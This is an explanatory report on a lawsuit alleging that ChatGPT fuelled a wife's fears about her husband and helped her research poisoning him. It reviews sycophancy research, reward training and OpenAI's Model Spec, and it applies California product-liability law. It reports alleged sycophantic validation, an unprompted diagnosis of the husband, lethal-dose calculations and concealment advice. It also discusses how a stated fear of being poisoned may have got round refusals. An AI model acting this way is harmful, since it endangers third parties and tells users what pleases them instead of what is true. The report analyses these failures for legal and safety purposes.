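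## Sycophancy and long conversations as the alleged mechanism

James Gates's description of ChatGPT as an echo chamber matches sycophancy, the known tendency of language models to validate users even at the expense of truth or safety. One of his law firms had already made sycophancy central to seven other lawsuits against OpenAI. Announcing those suits, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleged that OpenAI gave GPT-4o persistent memory, imitations of empathy and sycophantic replies to keep people using it. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this explanation. Sycophancy could well explain why a chatbot would take a wife's side against her husband, but it is a weaker explanation for why it would work out how much of a drug would kill him.

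### What sycophancy is, and what it is not

The simplest kind of sycophancy is agreement about a fact, as when a user writes that Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a broader kind, social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, opinions or self-image. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's words but still tells them what they probably hoped to hear. Social sycophancy is the kind relevant to the Gates case, and it is harder to detect because nobody can look up whether a person treated their spouse fairly.

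Sycophancy is easy to confuse with following instructions. If a user asks for a one-sided letter to her landlord and the model writes it, the model is following instructions. The model would be sycophantic if she asked for an honest opinion of the dispute and its answer depended on which side she was on. A tester can check for this by describing the same dispute twice, once from each side, and seeing whether the model agrees with the user both times.

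Empathy acknowledges a feeling ("That sounds frightening") without endorsing a belief ("he is dangerous"). In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of a reply separately from its content. Warmth had no significant effect on how right participants thought they were, but affirming content had a large one. A colder ChatGPT would therefore probably not have solved the problem James Gates describes.

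Failure to refuse, in which a model gives out dangerous information it should have withheld, is a separate fault from sycophancy. A model can do this to a stranger, without any flattery. A sycophantic model might agree that a woman's husband is plotting against her and still refuse every question about poison. The two faults can overlap, and Cheng and colleagues count helping a user carry out a spiteful plan as one way of affirming it. But they require different tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in early 2025 the company tested whether new models would help malicious users and could block a launch over the results, but it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

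### How training can reward agreement

OpenAI published that account of how it trains its models after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o. The company starts with a base model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

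The score combines several "reward signals". Some measure whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, and one may measure whether users like it. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal, and changing the weights can change which response scores highest.

Suppose a user complains about her husband and the model drafts two replies. The first asks what happened and mentions other explanations, and the second tells her she is right to be afraid. The balanced reply scores 0.8 on the company's main measure of quality and 0.5 on user approval, while the validating reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) If the main measure makes up 90 percent of the total and user approval the rest, the balanced reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If OpenAI raises the share of user approval to 40 percent, the validating reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training now pushes the model towards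 validation, even though nobody has told it to flatter and the balanced reply still scores higher on the main measure.

OpenAI believes something like this happened with its April 2025 update, which added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This and other changes, including some to memory, weakened the primary signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI admitted in a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

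User ratings are a poor guard against sycophancy because people tend to like agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them to make responses look better without improving them. A user who has just been told that her husband is entirely to blame may well give the response a thumbs-up, and that rating doesn't reflect her husband's view.

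### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI wrote that the new version had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

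The withdrawn version was available for less than a week, and the drug research described in the police affidavit began about ten weeks later, on 8 July. Cheryl Gates was reportedly using ChatGPT every day by the spring, so she may have discussed her marriage with that version. But it could not have produced the replies from July, August and September.

The episode is more useful to James Gates as evidence of what OpenAI knew. In its May account, published two months before the first alleged poisoning, OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. OpenAI can reply that it noticed the fault within days, withdrew the update and promised to test for sycophancy before future launches.

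Going back to an earlier version may not have removed the fault, however. Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy in several models, including GPT-4o, and based two of their experiments on disputes where GPT-4o had sided with a user whom other people judged to be wrong. They do not say how the version they tested compares with the one running in July 2025.

This evidence doesn't establish the Tech Justice Law Project's allegation that OpenAI chose sycophancy deliberately. OpenAI describes the April update as a mistake, and the arithmetic above shows how a company could make a model sycophantic without intending to. A company could also notice that agreeable models keep users coming back and do little to correct them. Internal emails and test results would be better evidence of OpenAI's motives than anything in the Gates chats.

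### Experiments on validation

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often models take the user's side. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts, including general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another language model judged whether each response affirmed what the user had done. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models affirmed 47 percent of the harmful acts. In 2,000 posts where Reddit readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

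The Reddit figure may exaggerate the problem. The researchers chose only posts with a verdict against the writer, so a model could err only by siding with the writer, and some of its errors may have come from poor judgment instead of flattery. The result for harmful acts is closer to the Gates allegations, though the published examples, such as forging a supervisor's signature, are much less serious than poisoning someone.

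The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to see how sycophancy affects users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Compared with people given a non-sycophantic chatbot, those given a sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of roughly 25 percent. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a written dilemma. Telling participants that a reply came from a human instead of an AI made no significant difference.

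The preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests a reason. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider their perspective. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but it suggests checking Cheryl Gates's logs for how often ChatGPT asked about her husband's point of view.

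Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This fits OpenAI's account that the users who tried its faulty April 2025 update liked it.

The experiments are limited as evidence in the Gates case. The researchers chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, and they asked participants what they would do right after a single conversation. It would be unethical to test whether months of validation make someone violent. The study makes it plausible that ChatGPT could have hardened a wife's view of her husband, but becoming less willing to apologize is a far smaller change than becoming willing to poison someone.

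### Why long conversations matter

Training changes a model for all its users, and ChatGPT does not retrain itself on one person's chats as they happen. Cheryl Gates's thumbs-up ratings therefore would not have taught it to agree with her in particular. Any adaptation to her that summer would have come mainly through context, the text the model receives with each new message. This normally includes the conversation so far, with the model's own replies. If ChatGPT agreed in an early reply that her husband was dangerous, that claim became part of the context for the next reply.

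*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models cope when information arrives gradually. The researchers split the instructions for programming, mathematics and writing tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average scores fell from about 90 percent with the full instructions to 65 percent with the split ones. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations. The models tended to guess at missing details, commit to an answer too early and keep relying on it after new information showed it was wrong.

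These tests measured competence and included no dangerous requests, but the same tendency could produce the failure alleged here. If ChatGPT assumed early on that Cheryl Gates was a potential victim, it may have kept interpreting her questions that way after they no longer made sense coming from a victim.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the drop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants. They report that a method aimed at this problem recovers much of the lost performance. Their explanation fits the Gates allegations a little better, since the complaint is largely about a misread purpose. But the simulated users wanted the model to understand them, whereas James Gates alleges that his wife's stated reason was a cover.

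Memory can carry a misreading into new chats. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of sycophancy across separate sessions, found that memory systems may increase it. The systems it describes extract short notes from a conversation, retrieve the relevant ones when the user starts another, and insert them into the context. If "the user says her husband spies on her" is saved as "the user's husband spies on her," the note no longer shows that this is only her side of the story.

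*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a study chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had five models answer requests for personal advice, with and without this history. A short profile of the user, like those created by memory features, made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 percent more likely to give overly agreeable advice. The increase was 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model. Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable even when the history was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from context length alone.

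The study did not include GPT-4o, and 38 students are a small sample. Two weeks is also much shorter than the months described in the complaint. As of May 2025, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats for paying subscribers in April 2025 and gave free users a lighter version in June, so the feature was widely available by July. Without knowing Cheryl Gates's settings, people outside the case can't tell how much of her story carried over from one chat to the next.

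A long context can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, during the period of the alleged research. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a user who mentions suicide. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI added that it was still researching how to keep the model's behavior reliable across separate conversations.

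This public statement from OpenAI probably helps James Gates more than any other, because it describes a weakness in ChatGPT itself and does not depend on one faulty update. But its example concerns suicide, and OpenAI did not say how often the weakness appeared or how long a conversation had to be before it did.

### Where newer models stand

OpenAI says that in its own tests, GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25 percent less often than GPT-4o. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

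OpenAI made a larger change in October. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77 to 91 percent for suicide and from 50 to 97 percent for emotional dependence. OpenAI also reported that the model was over 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations. However, these results concern danger to the user, and a model that handles suicidal users well may still help someone who wants to hurt another person.

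OpenAI addressed that danger more directly in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), which describes users who give a subtle sign of harmful intent in one chat and ask a related question in another, where the question looks innocent. To connect the two, ChatGPT now uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time and consults only when there is a serious concern.

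In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 16 percent for harm to others and by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 52 percent for harm to others and by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. A 52 percent improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 30 in 100 to about 46, or from 60 to about 91. The tests also used cases chosen to be difficult, so the results do not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

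There is some independent evidence of progress on sycophancy. Jain and colleagues found that neither a user's history nor a memory profile significantly changed how agreeable GPT-5.1 was in their test. The model could still have been sycophantic without either.

### How well the explanation fits the Gates allegations

Sycophancy best explains the alleged conversations about the marriage. Gator 107.9, a radio station carrying iHeartRadio's digest of the news coverage, reports that Cheryl Gates treated ChatGPT as a confidant and that, according to the complaint, it validated her fears. A model that tended to agree with users and had only her account might well have described her husband as controlling.

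Sycophancy is a weaker explanation if, as James Gates also alleges, ChatGPT gave her new reasons to be afraid, because agreement can strengthen only a belief the user already holds. A sycophantic model might still add to a user's story while supporting it, for example by suggesting a diagnosis to explain behavior she had already complained about. The alleged remark about a psychiatric disorder could have arisen this way, but the published excerpts do not include the messages before it.

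Through his lawyers, James Gates calls some of his wife's fears delusions. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* cites a March 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, which found that chatbots may validate or amplify delusional beliefs, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis. There is no public report that Cheryl Gates has such a vulnerability, and the review cannot show that her fears were delusions.

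The danger of the alleged answers about poison depends less on sycophancy. The alleged reply about the autopsy, which Daily Pioneer quotes, is clearly sycophantic because it praises her reason for asking. But any information about hiding a poison would have been just as dangerous if OpenAI had trained the model to leave out the praise. The alleged calculations of lethal amounts would also have been just as dangerous without flattery, since they mainly involve arithmetic.

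Weak refusal is a simpler explanation for those answers. GPT-4o might have given them to anyone who asked in a similar way. Or it might normally have refused such questions but made an exception for someone who said she was afraid of being poisoned. A user may give a false reason to get past a model's safeguards, but a sincere fear could have had the same effect. This second explanation overlaps with sycophancy, since accepting a doubtful reason without question is a kind of agreement.

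The decline of safeguards in long conversations may matter less than it seems. The complaint reportedly describes at least 25 separate conversations about poisoning, and no report gives the length of any of them. If most were short, the decline OpenAI admitted in August 2025 would not explain them very well. The lack of a check across separate chats would explain more, at least for questions that looked harmless on their own.

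If the excerpts are accurate, more than one thing probably went wrong. Sycophancy may have encouraged her fears and made her stated reason for asking seem acceptable, but ChatGPT could not have given the dangerous details unless its refusals had also failed. These failures need different fixes. Changing the reward signals might reduce validation, but the court order James Gates wants, which would make OpenAI detect and interrupt planning for violence, mostly addresses the failures of refusal and detection.

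### What the full logs would have to show

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the conversations.

| Explanation | Pattern in the logs |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | ChatGPT's view of James Gates follows his wife's, becoming harsher when she is angry and kinder when she has doubts about her suspicions |
| Weak refusal | ChatGPT answers dangerous questions in short chats, even when she gives no reason for asking |
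| Defensive framing | ChatGPT refuses a question, then answers it once she says that she fears being poisoned |
| Decline in a long chat | ChatGPT refuses early on, then answers a similar question many messages later without any new reason |
| No check across chats | Each chat looks fairly innocent alone, and the danger is obvious only when someone reads them together |

The moments when Cheryl Gates doubted herself could be especially informative. If ChatGPT agreed when she wrote that she might be imagining things, it was probably matching what she said. If it still described her husband as a threat, sycophancy would be a poor explanation, and the claim that ChatGPT created some of her fear would be stronger.

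Besides the messages, investigators would need her settings, the exact version of the model behind each reply, and the memory notes, because a reply that seems unprompted in one chat may depend on a note from another. They should also read her ordinary conversations, since a model that sided with her about gardening and report templates was probably agreeable in general.

A better test would be to replay the conversations. Experts could give the same version of GPT-4o her questions with the earlier messages, without them, and without the statement that she feared her husband. They would have to repeat each trial many times because the model's answers can vary. If GPT-4o answered the questions nearly every time without the earlier messages, weak refusal would be the main problem. If it answered only after weeks of complaints about the marriage, the case for sycophancy and accumulated context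 would be much stronger. The test would require OpenAI to have kept that version. OpenAI's statement in the overdose case that an earlier version is no longer available may mean only that the public can no longer use it.

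## OpenAI's Model Spec as a measure of what went wrong

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, already covered many of the situations in James Gates's complaint. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "our formal framework for model behavior". If the reported excerpts are accurate, ChatGPT broke the Spec's most binding rules when it calculated lethal amounts and gave advice on concealment. Its alleged remarks about the marriage are harder to judge, partly because looser rules applied to them.

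### How the document works

The Spec combines rules with commentary and short sample conversations, in which OpenAI labels some replies compliant and others violations. Every rule has a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. In the version of 11 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) put "platform" rules at the top, where neither users nor outside businesses can change them. Instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, come next, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines are at the bottom, and the model can drop one if the context suggests the user would prefer something else.

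In one sample, a balding professor asks the model to roast him and it does, because the rule against insulting people is a user-level default that he can waive. The model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, whatever reason the user gives, because the ban on dangerous instructions is a platform rule.

OpenAI uses the Model Spec to guide training, rather than having ChatGPT refer to it before each reply. This training makes the desired behavior more likely but cannot guarantee it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

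*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, also describes significant gaps. One of its examples is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said afterwards that the Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy, so the company has used the document to identify a fault in GPT-4o, much as James Gates wants a court to do.

### Which version applied

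The April 2025 version of the Model Spec is the fairest measure of most of the conversations about poison. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… ill-advised*, the suit says that Cheryl Gates began using ChatGPT in early 2025. The first draft of the Spec, from May 2024, may therefore have covered her first weeks, but OpenAI (2025) replaced it on 12 February. The April version was current on 8 July, when the alleged drug research began, and on both days when her husband says he was incapacitated. OpenAI published another version on 12 September, about two and a half weeks before the research reportedly ended.

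OpenAI trains a model before releasing it, so a model in use on a given day may have learned from an older version of the Model Spec. But the basic prohibition on facilitating illegal activity is older than any of the conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first draft, includes the rule that the model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity".

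By October 2025, OpenAI had split the platform level into "root" rules, which nothing can override, and "system" rules, which OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users. OpenAI also committed to never letting its models facilitate severe harms such as "acts of violence". Its examples of violence include genocide, war crimes and torture, so it is unclear whether the commitment covers a plan to poison one person. In its October announcement about sensitive conversations, OpenAI described other new wording, which says models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress. Those changes address the alleged conversations about the marriage more directly than anything in the April version.

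### The rules and the alleged replies

The rule against sycophancy is the most relevant to the conversations about the marriage. OpenAI wanted the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" that would not change its position just to agree with the user. If ChatGPT called James Gates controlling and abusive only because his wife did, it broke this rule. The few published replies do not show why ChatGPT took the positions it did, so they cannot establish a violation.

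The sycophancy rule was also a user-level default, which users could override. In another sample, a frustrated user writes "I don't want to hear about both sides!" and the reply given as compliant with the Spec agrees to take the user's perspective from then on. If Cheryl Gates gave ChatGPT a similar instruction, the Spec would have allowed some one-sidedness.

It would not have justified inventing facts about her husband. 凤凰网 reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT suggested that he had a psychiatric disorder and encouraged her to defend herself against his "narcissistic, manipulative" personality. OpenAI's rule for mental health conversations was to avoid "providing diagnoses". The company evidently wrote the rule with users' own health in mind, but diagnosing an absent husband from his wife's account is at least as unreliable as diagnosing the user.

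A stricter rule applied when Cheryl Gates asked about poison and said she feared being poisoned. OpenAI allowed neutral facts about subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses, but not "detailed step-by-step instructions, calculations, or strategic insights" that could increase the danger. In OpenAI's example, the model may describe an illegal drug and warn about it, but must not explain how to make it. That ban applies "regardless of context", so a sincere fear of poisoning would not have entitled her to more detail.

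ChatGPT could therefore have confirmed that the garden plant was poisonous and described the danger. If it explained how to prepare and give the poison, as alleged, it broke the rule. The answer about whether an autopsy would detect the poison is harder to judge. Anyone can find that information in a toxicology textbook, but it could also count as a strategic insight for someone choosing a poison.

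Her later questions about her husband also raised the issue of intent. Under the April rules, ChatGPT should refuse to help users who "indicate illicit intent", even with information it would give to someone else. In OpenAI's example, a user who simply asks for the volume of a spherical bomb should get an answer, but one who wants help building the bomb, and needs the volume to buy enough explosives, should get a refusal. Refusing to discuss the bomb but then doing the calculation also violates the rules.

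Working out how much of a drug would kill a man of a particular weight is a similar calculation. OpenAI could argue that Cheryl Gates's intent was unclear. Under the Spec, the model should normally comply when intent is unclear, unless another rule prohibits the answer. The rule on dangerous information prohibited calculations of this kind, so the alleged replies broke the Spec whatever she intended.

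The April version also covered what the assistant should do besides refuse. In an example where a user writes "I want to shoot someone", OpenAI preferred a reply that offers support and suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional, and it marked a bare refusal as a minor fault. A separate platform rule required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm when it identified a dangerous situation. However, in an example about a stranger outside the user's home, OpenAI labeled a reply "overstepping" because the assistant said it was contacting the police itself. The Spec therefore supports James Gates's complaint that ChatGPT did not refer his wife to anyone, but not an argument that the model should have called the police.

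The alleged advice on concealment is the clearest breach. The Model Spec prohibited guidance for illicit activity and "improvements to user-provided plans". It used the example of shoplifting, where the model should help a shopkeeper prevent theft but refuse to give tips for getting away with it. A person who asks how to poison someone without being caught has already revealed their purpose. If Cheryl Gates asked about deleting her chats to avoid being caught, the reply broke this rule too. A false promise that deletion was permanent would also have broken a lower-level rule on factual accuracy, even if she had asked only to protect her privacy.

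OpenAI also wanted ChatGPT to avoid judging or lecturing people. The model was to "assume best intentions" when a request was ambiguous, and to refuse without "being judgmental, condescending, or shaming the user". These instructions concern tone and doubtful cases. They do not require answering a dangerous question or approving of the person who asks it. A nonjudgmental reply to the autopsy question would not have commented on her motives, but ChatGPT allegedly praised them.

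### Were the rules broken, or too permissive?

James Gates argues that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules and that the rules were too permissive. According to 凤凰网, he objects to OpenAI's position that ChatGPT should not "judge" or "lecture" people who ask about certain drugs. He says the tone of a published example is "strikingly similar" to that of his wife's conversations (quotations translated back from Chinese).

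In the example, headed "When a user asks about drug use", someone asks whether it is bad to use fentanyl, a powerful opioid, twice a week. In the approved reply, the assistant warns of overdose and addiction and suggests a healthcare provider or support group. In the rejected reply, the assistant gives many of the same warnings, but first apologizes and says it "cannot in good conscience" endorse the drug. The main difference is that the rejected reply expresses moral disapproval.

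The two conversations may well be similar in tone, since both treat a deadly subject calmly. A reader could fairly find the approved reply too mild for someone who might soon die of an overdose. But it contains no instructions or encouragement, and the person at risk is the user. The example also appears under a guideline, which has the lowest level of authority, so it could not have permitted anything that a platform rule prohibited. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used this example to train GPT-4o.

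His lawyers could make a stronger argument from a different passage. OpenAI wrote that when a user's intent was unclear, the assistant should "never ask the user to clarify" it in order to decide whether to refuse. The instruction is defensible because a person planning a crime can lie, and innocent people may resent having to explain themselves. But it removed one opportunity to notice that Cheryl Gates's questions no longer fitted her stated fear.

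OpenAI also recognized that people could get harmful information by changing how they asked for it. For example, a thief could misuse advice meant for shopkeepers, which OpenAI called "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". The company may defend itself against James Gates with the same reasoning. However, its sample answer to the shopkeeper leaves out detailed instructions for stealing, while ChatGPT allegedly gave Gates's wife detailed instructions for poisoning.

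The two arguments conflict only if he applies them to the same reply, because a lethal calculation cannot both break the rules and be allowed by them. He can instead argue that ChatGPT broke the rules when it gave the calculation, and that it had not questioned her earlier because the rules were permissive. That leniency might have kept her asking until she reached a question that ChatGPT should have refused. California also lets plaintiffs plead alternative theories, even inconsistent ones, before they know which the evidence will support.

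The argument that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules is still the better one. If ChatGPT had followed the April version, it would have withheld the most dangerous answers, however politely it treated her. The accusation that Sam Altman loosened safeguards has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promoted freedom to use AI "without arbitrary restrictions", but it also promised to keep guardrails against real harm, and the April version still banned dangerous instructions.

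### What a company's own standard can do in court

California courts have long allowed jurors to consider an organization's own safety rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the state's supreme court treated police safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. The court reasoned that an organization's rules reflect an informed judgment about which precautions it can take without sacrificing its purpose. Jurors can still decide that reasonable care required more or less than the rules did.

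The Model Spec could help James Gates by showing that OpenAI considered a refusal to calculate lethal amounts compatible with a useful product. It does not show that engineers could make GPT-4o refuse reliably, especially as OpenAI admits that its models fall short. Evidence of a model that did refuse would be more persuasive. In the overdose case against OpenAI, the family alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to answer their relative's drug questions and that an updated model began coaching him in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law. If true, this suggests that refusal was technically possible, although the earlier model may also have refused many harmless questions.

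The Model Spec is stronger evidence that OpenAI foresaw the danger. Its examples cover bombs, shootings and people who disguise a harmful request, so the company could hardly claim that nobody expected a user to seek help with violence. A court will weigh both feasibility and foreseeability when it considers whether ChatGPT's design was defective.

The October 2025 changes may be harder to use as evidence. California generally does not allow evidence of later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this restriction does not apply to strict product liability. Jurors might therefore be allowed to consider the later version for a strict liability claim but not for a negligence claim.

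A published standard can also be a statement to consumers. Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, over the death of Adam Raine, includes a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and deceptive business practices. Florida's Attorney General has sued OpenAI partly under the state's consumer protection statute. A private plaintiff in California who alleges deception generally has to show that they relied on the misleading statement, while a state does not usually have to show that a particular customer believed it.

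This would be difficult for James Gates. He suggested ChatGPT to his wife, but no report says he had read the Model Spec or chosen the product because of it. OpenAI could also point to its warning that its models do not fully follow the document. A reader who saw that warning could not reasonably treat the rules as a guarantee.

The Spec does not by itself create a legal duty to James Gates. A judge decides whether OpenAI owed him a duty of care, and a company does not normally take on such a duty just by adopting a policy stricter than the law requires. If the judge finds a duty, the Spec can help jurors decide whether OpenAI met it.

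OpenAI's unpublished instructions may be more useful than the public ones because they could show what OpenAI told the people who rated replies about poison. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses the February 2025 version, one participant relayed an OpenAI researcher's assurance that the public text was the full final document, though OpenAI used some additional details in training. The October version says that the public text "may not include every detail" but is fully consistent with how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

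### Would liability discourage publication?

OpenAI could object that using the Spec against it would punish openness. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that publishing such a document helps outsiders tell whether a bad response was intended and whether a company met its own standard. If plaintiffs' lawyers search every sample conversation for a useful phrase, companies may replace the samples with vague principles, or publish nothing. Outsiders would then lose the part of the document they learn the most from.

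The main reply is that secrecy would not protect a company for long. Once a lawsuit reaches discovery, a plaintiff can demand internal rules as well as public ones, and jurors may be less forgiving of a company that knew about a danger and kept its rules to itself. Mowshowitz also lists taking responsibility among the reasons to publish, and a company takes little responsibility if nobody can cite its promises when it breaks them.

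Publishing the Spec still puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, because James Gates's lawyers could quote it before OpenAI had handed over any internal documents. A judge could reduce that disadvantage by telling jurors that falling short of an ambitious standard is not automatically careless. The jurors could still use the Spec to decide what OpenAI knew and could have done.

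## Whether a chatbot can be a defective product

James Gates can use the Model Spec only to support a legal claim. Hindustan Times counted nine claims in his lawsuit, but no report lists them. The closest guides are two June 2026 complaints by Tech Justice Law, one of his law firms: *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Each has seven claims.

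| Claim | Lines | Carrier | Fit with the Gates allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | Yes | Yes | Good, if ChatGPT is a product |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | Yes | Yes | Weaker, because it is unclear what warning would have helped |
| Negligence, design defect | Yes | Yes | Good, if OpenAI owed him a duty of care |
| Negligence, failure to warn | Yes | Yes | Weaker, for the same reason as the strict liability version |
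| Unfair Competition Law | Yes | Yes | Could support an injunction but not damages |
| Negligence under California's business code | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Negligent undertaking | Yes | No | Possible, if OpenAI took on the job of spotting dangerous users and did it carelessly |
| Wrongful death and survival action (two claims) | No | Yes | None, because he survived |

Even if James Gates copied every claim in the Lines complaint, we could only guess at the other two of his nine. One might be aiding and abetting, since he alleges that ChatGPT helped carry out the poisoning. The other might be intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit over a boy's death, included that claim.

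### What the main claims require

Under strict product liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. California's supreme court adopted the rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a power tool injured a man. The court reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the people who suffer them usually cannot protect themselves. If the rule covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could lose even if it tested GPT-4o thoroughly.

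Negligence depends on the company's conduct, so jurors would ask whether a reasonably careful developer, knowing what OpenAI knew in 2025, would have released the same model with the same safeguards. James Gates would also need to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to him as a non-user.

A failure-to-warn claim can rest on either theory. Even under strict liability, the plaintiff must show that the company knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science of the time, as the state's supreme court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about sycophancy after publicly describing the problem in May 2025.

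It is harder to say what warning would have protected James Gates. A notice that ChatGPT tends to take the user's side might have made his wife doubt its remarks about him. But if she was looking for a way to poison him, a warning would probably not have stopped her from using a correct answer. The design claims fit his allegations better because they concern whether ChatGPT should have given the answer at all.

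### California's two tests for a defective design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits.

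James Gates has good reason to invoke the consumer expectations test, because few people would expect an assistant that writes report templates to work out how much medicine would kill someone's husband. Misuse does not defeat the claim if it was foreseeable, and OpenAI had written rules for users seeking help with violence. OpenAI might answer that Cheryl Gates got what she asked for, but the test concerns what ordinary users expect, so her own wishes do not settle it.

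*Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about a car's behavior in a collision, gives OpenAI a better objection. The state's supreme court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where people's everyday experience tells them how safe a product should be. Drivers know that a car should not explode while idling at a traffic light, but they don't know how its frame should behave in every kind of crash. A judge could well let jurors apply the test to ChatGPT's response to an open request for help drugging someone's drink, but not to its response to the question about an autopsy, because a good answer to that question depends on difficult choices about how far to trust the user.

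For those harder exchanges, James Gates would need the risk-benefit test. Jurors would consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. If Gates proved that the design caused his injury, OpenAI would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This would help Gates considerably, because OpenAI holds nearly all the test results.

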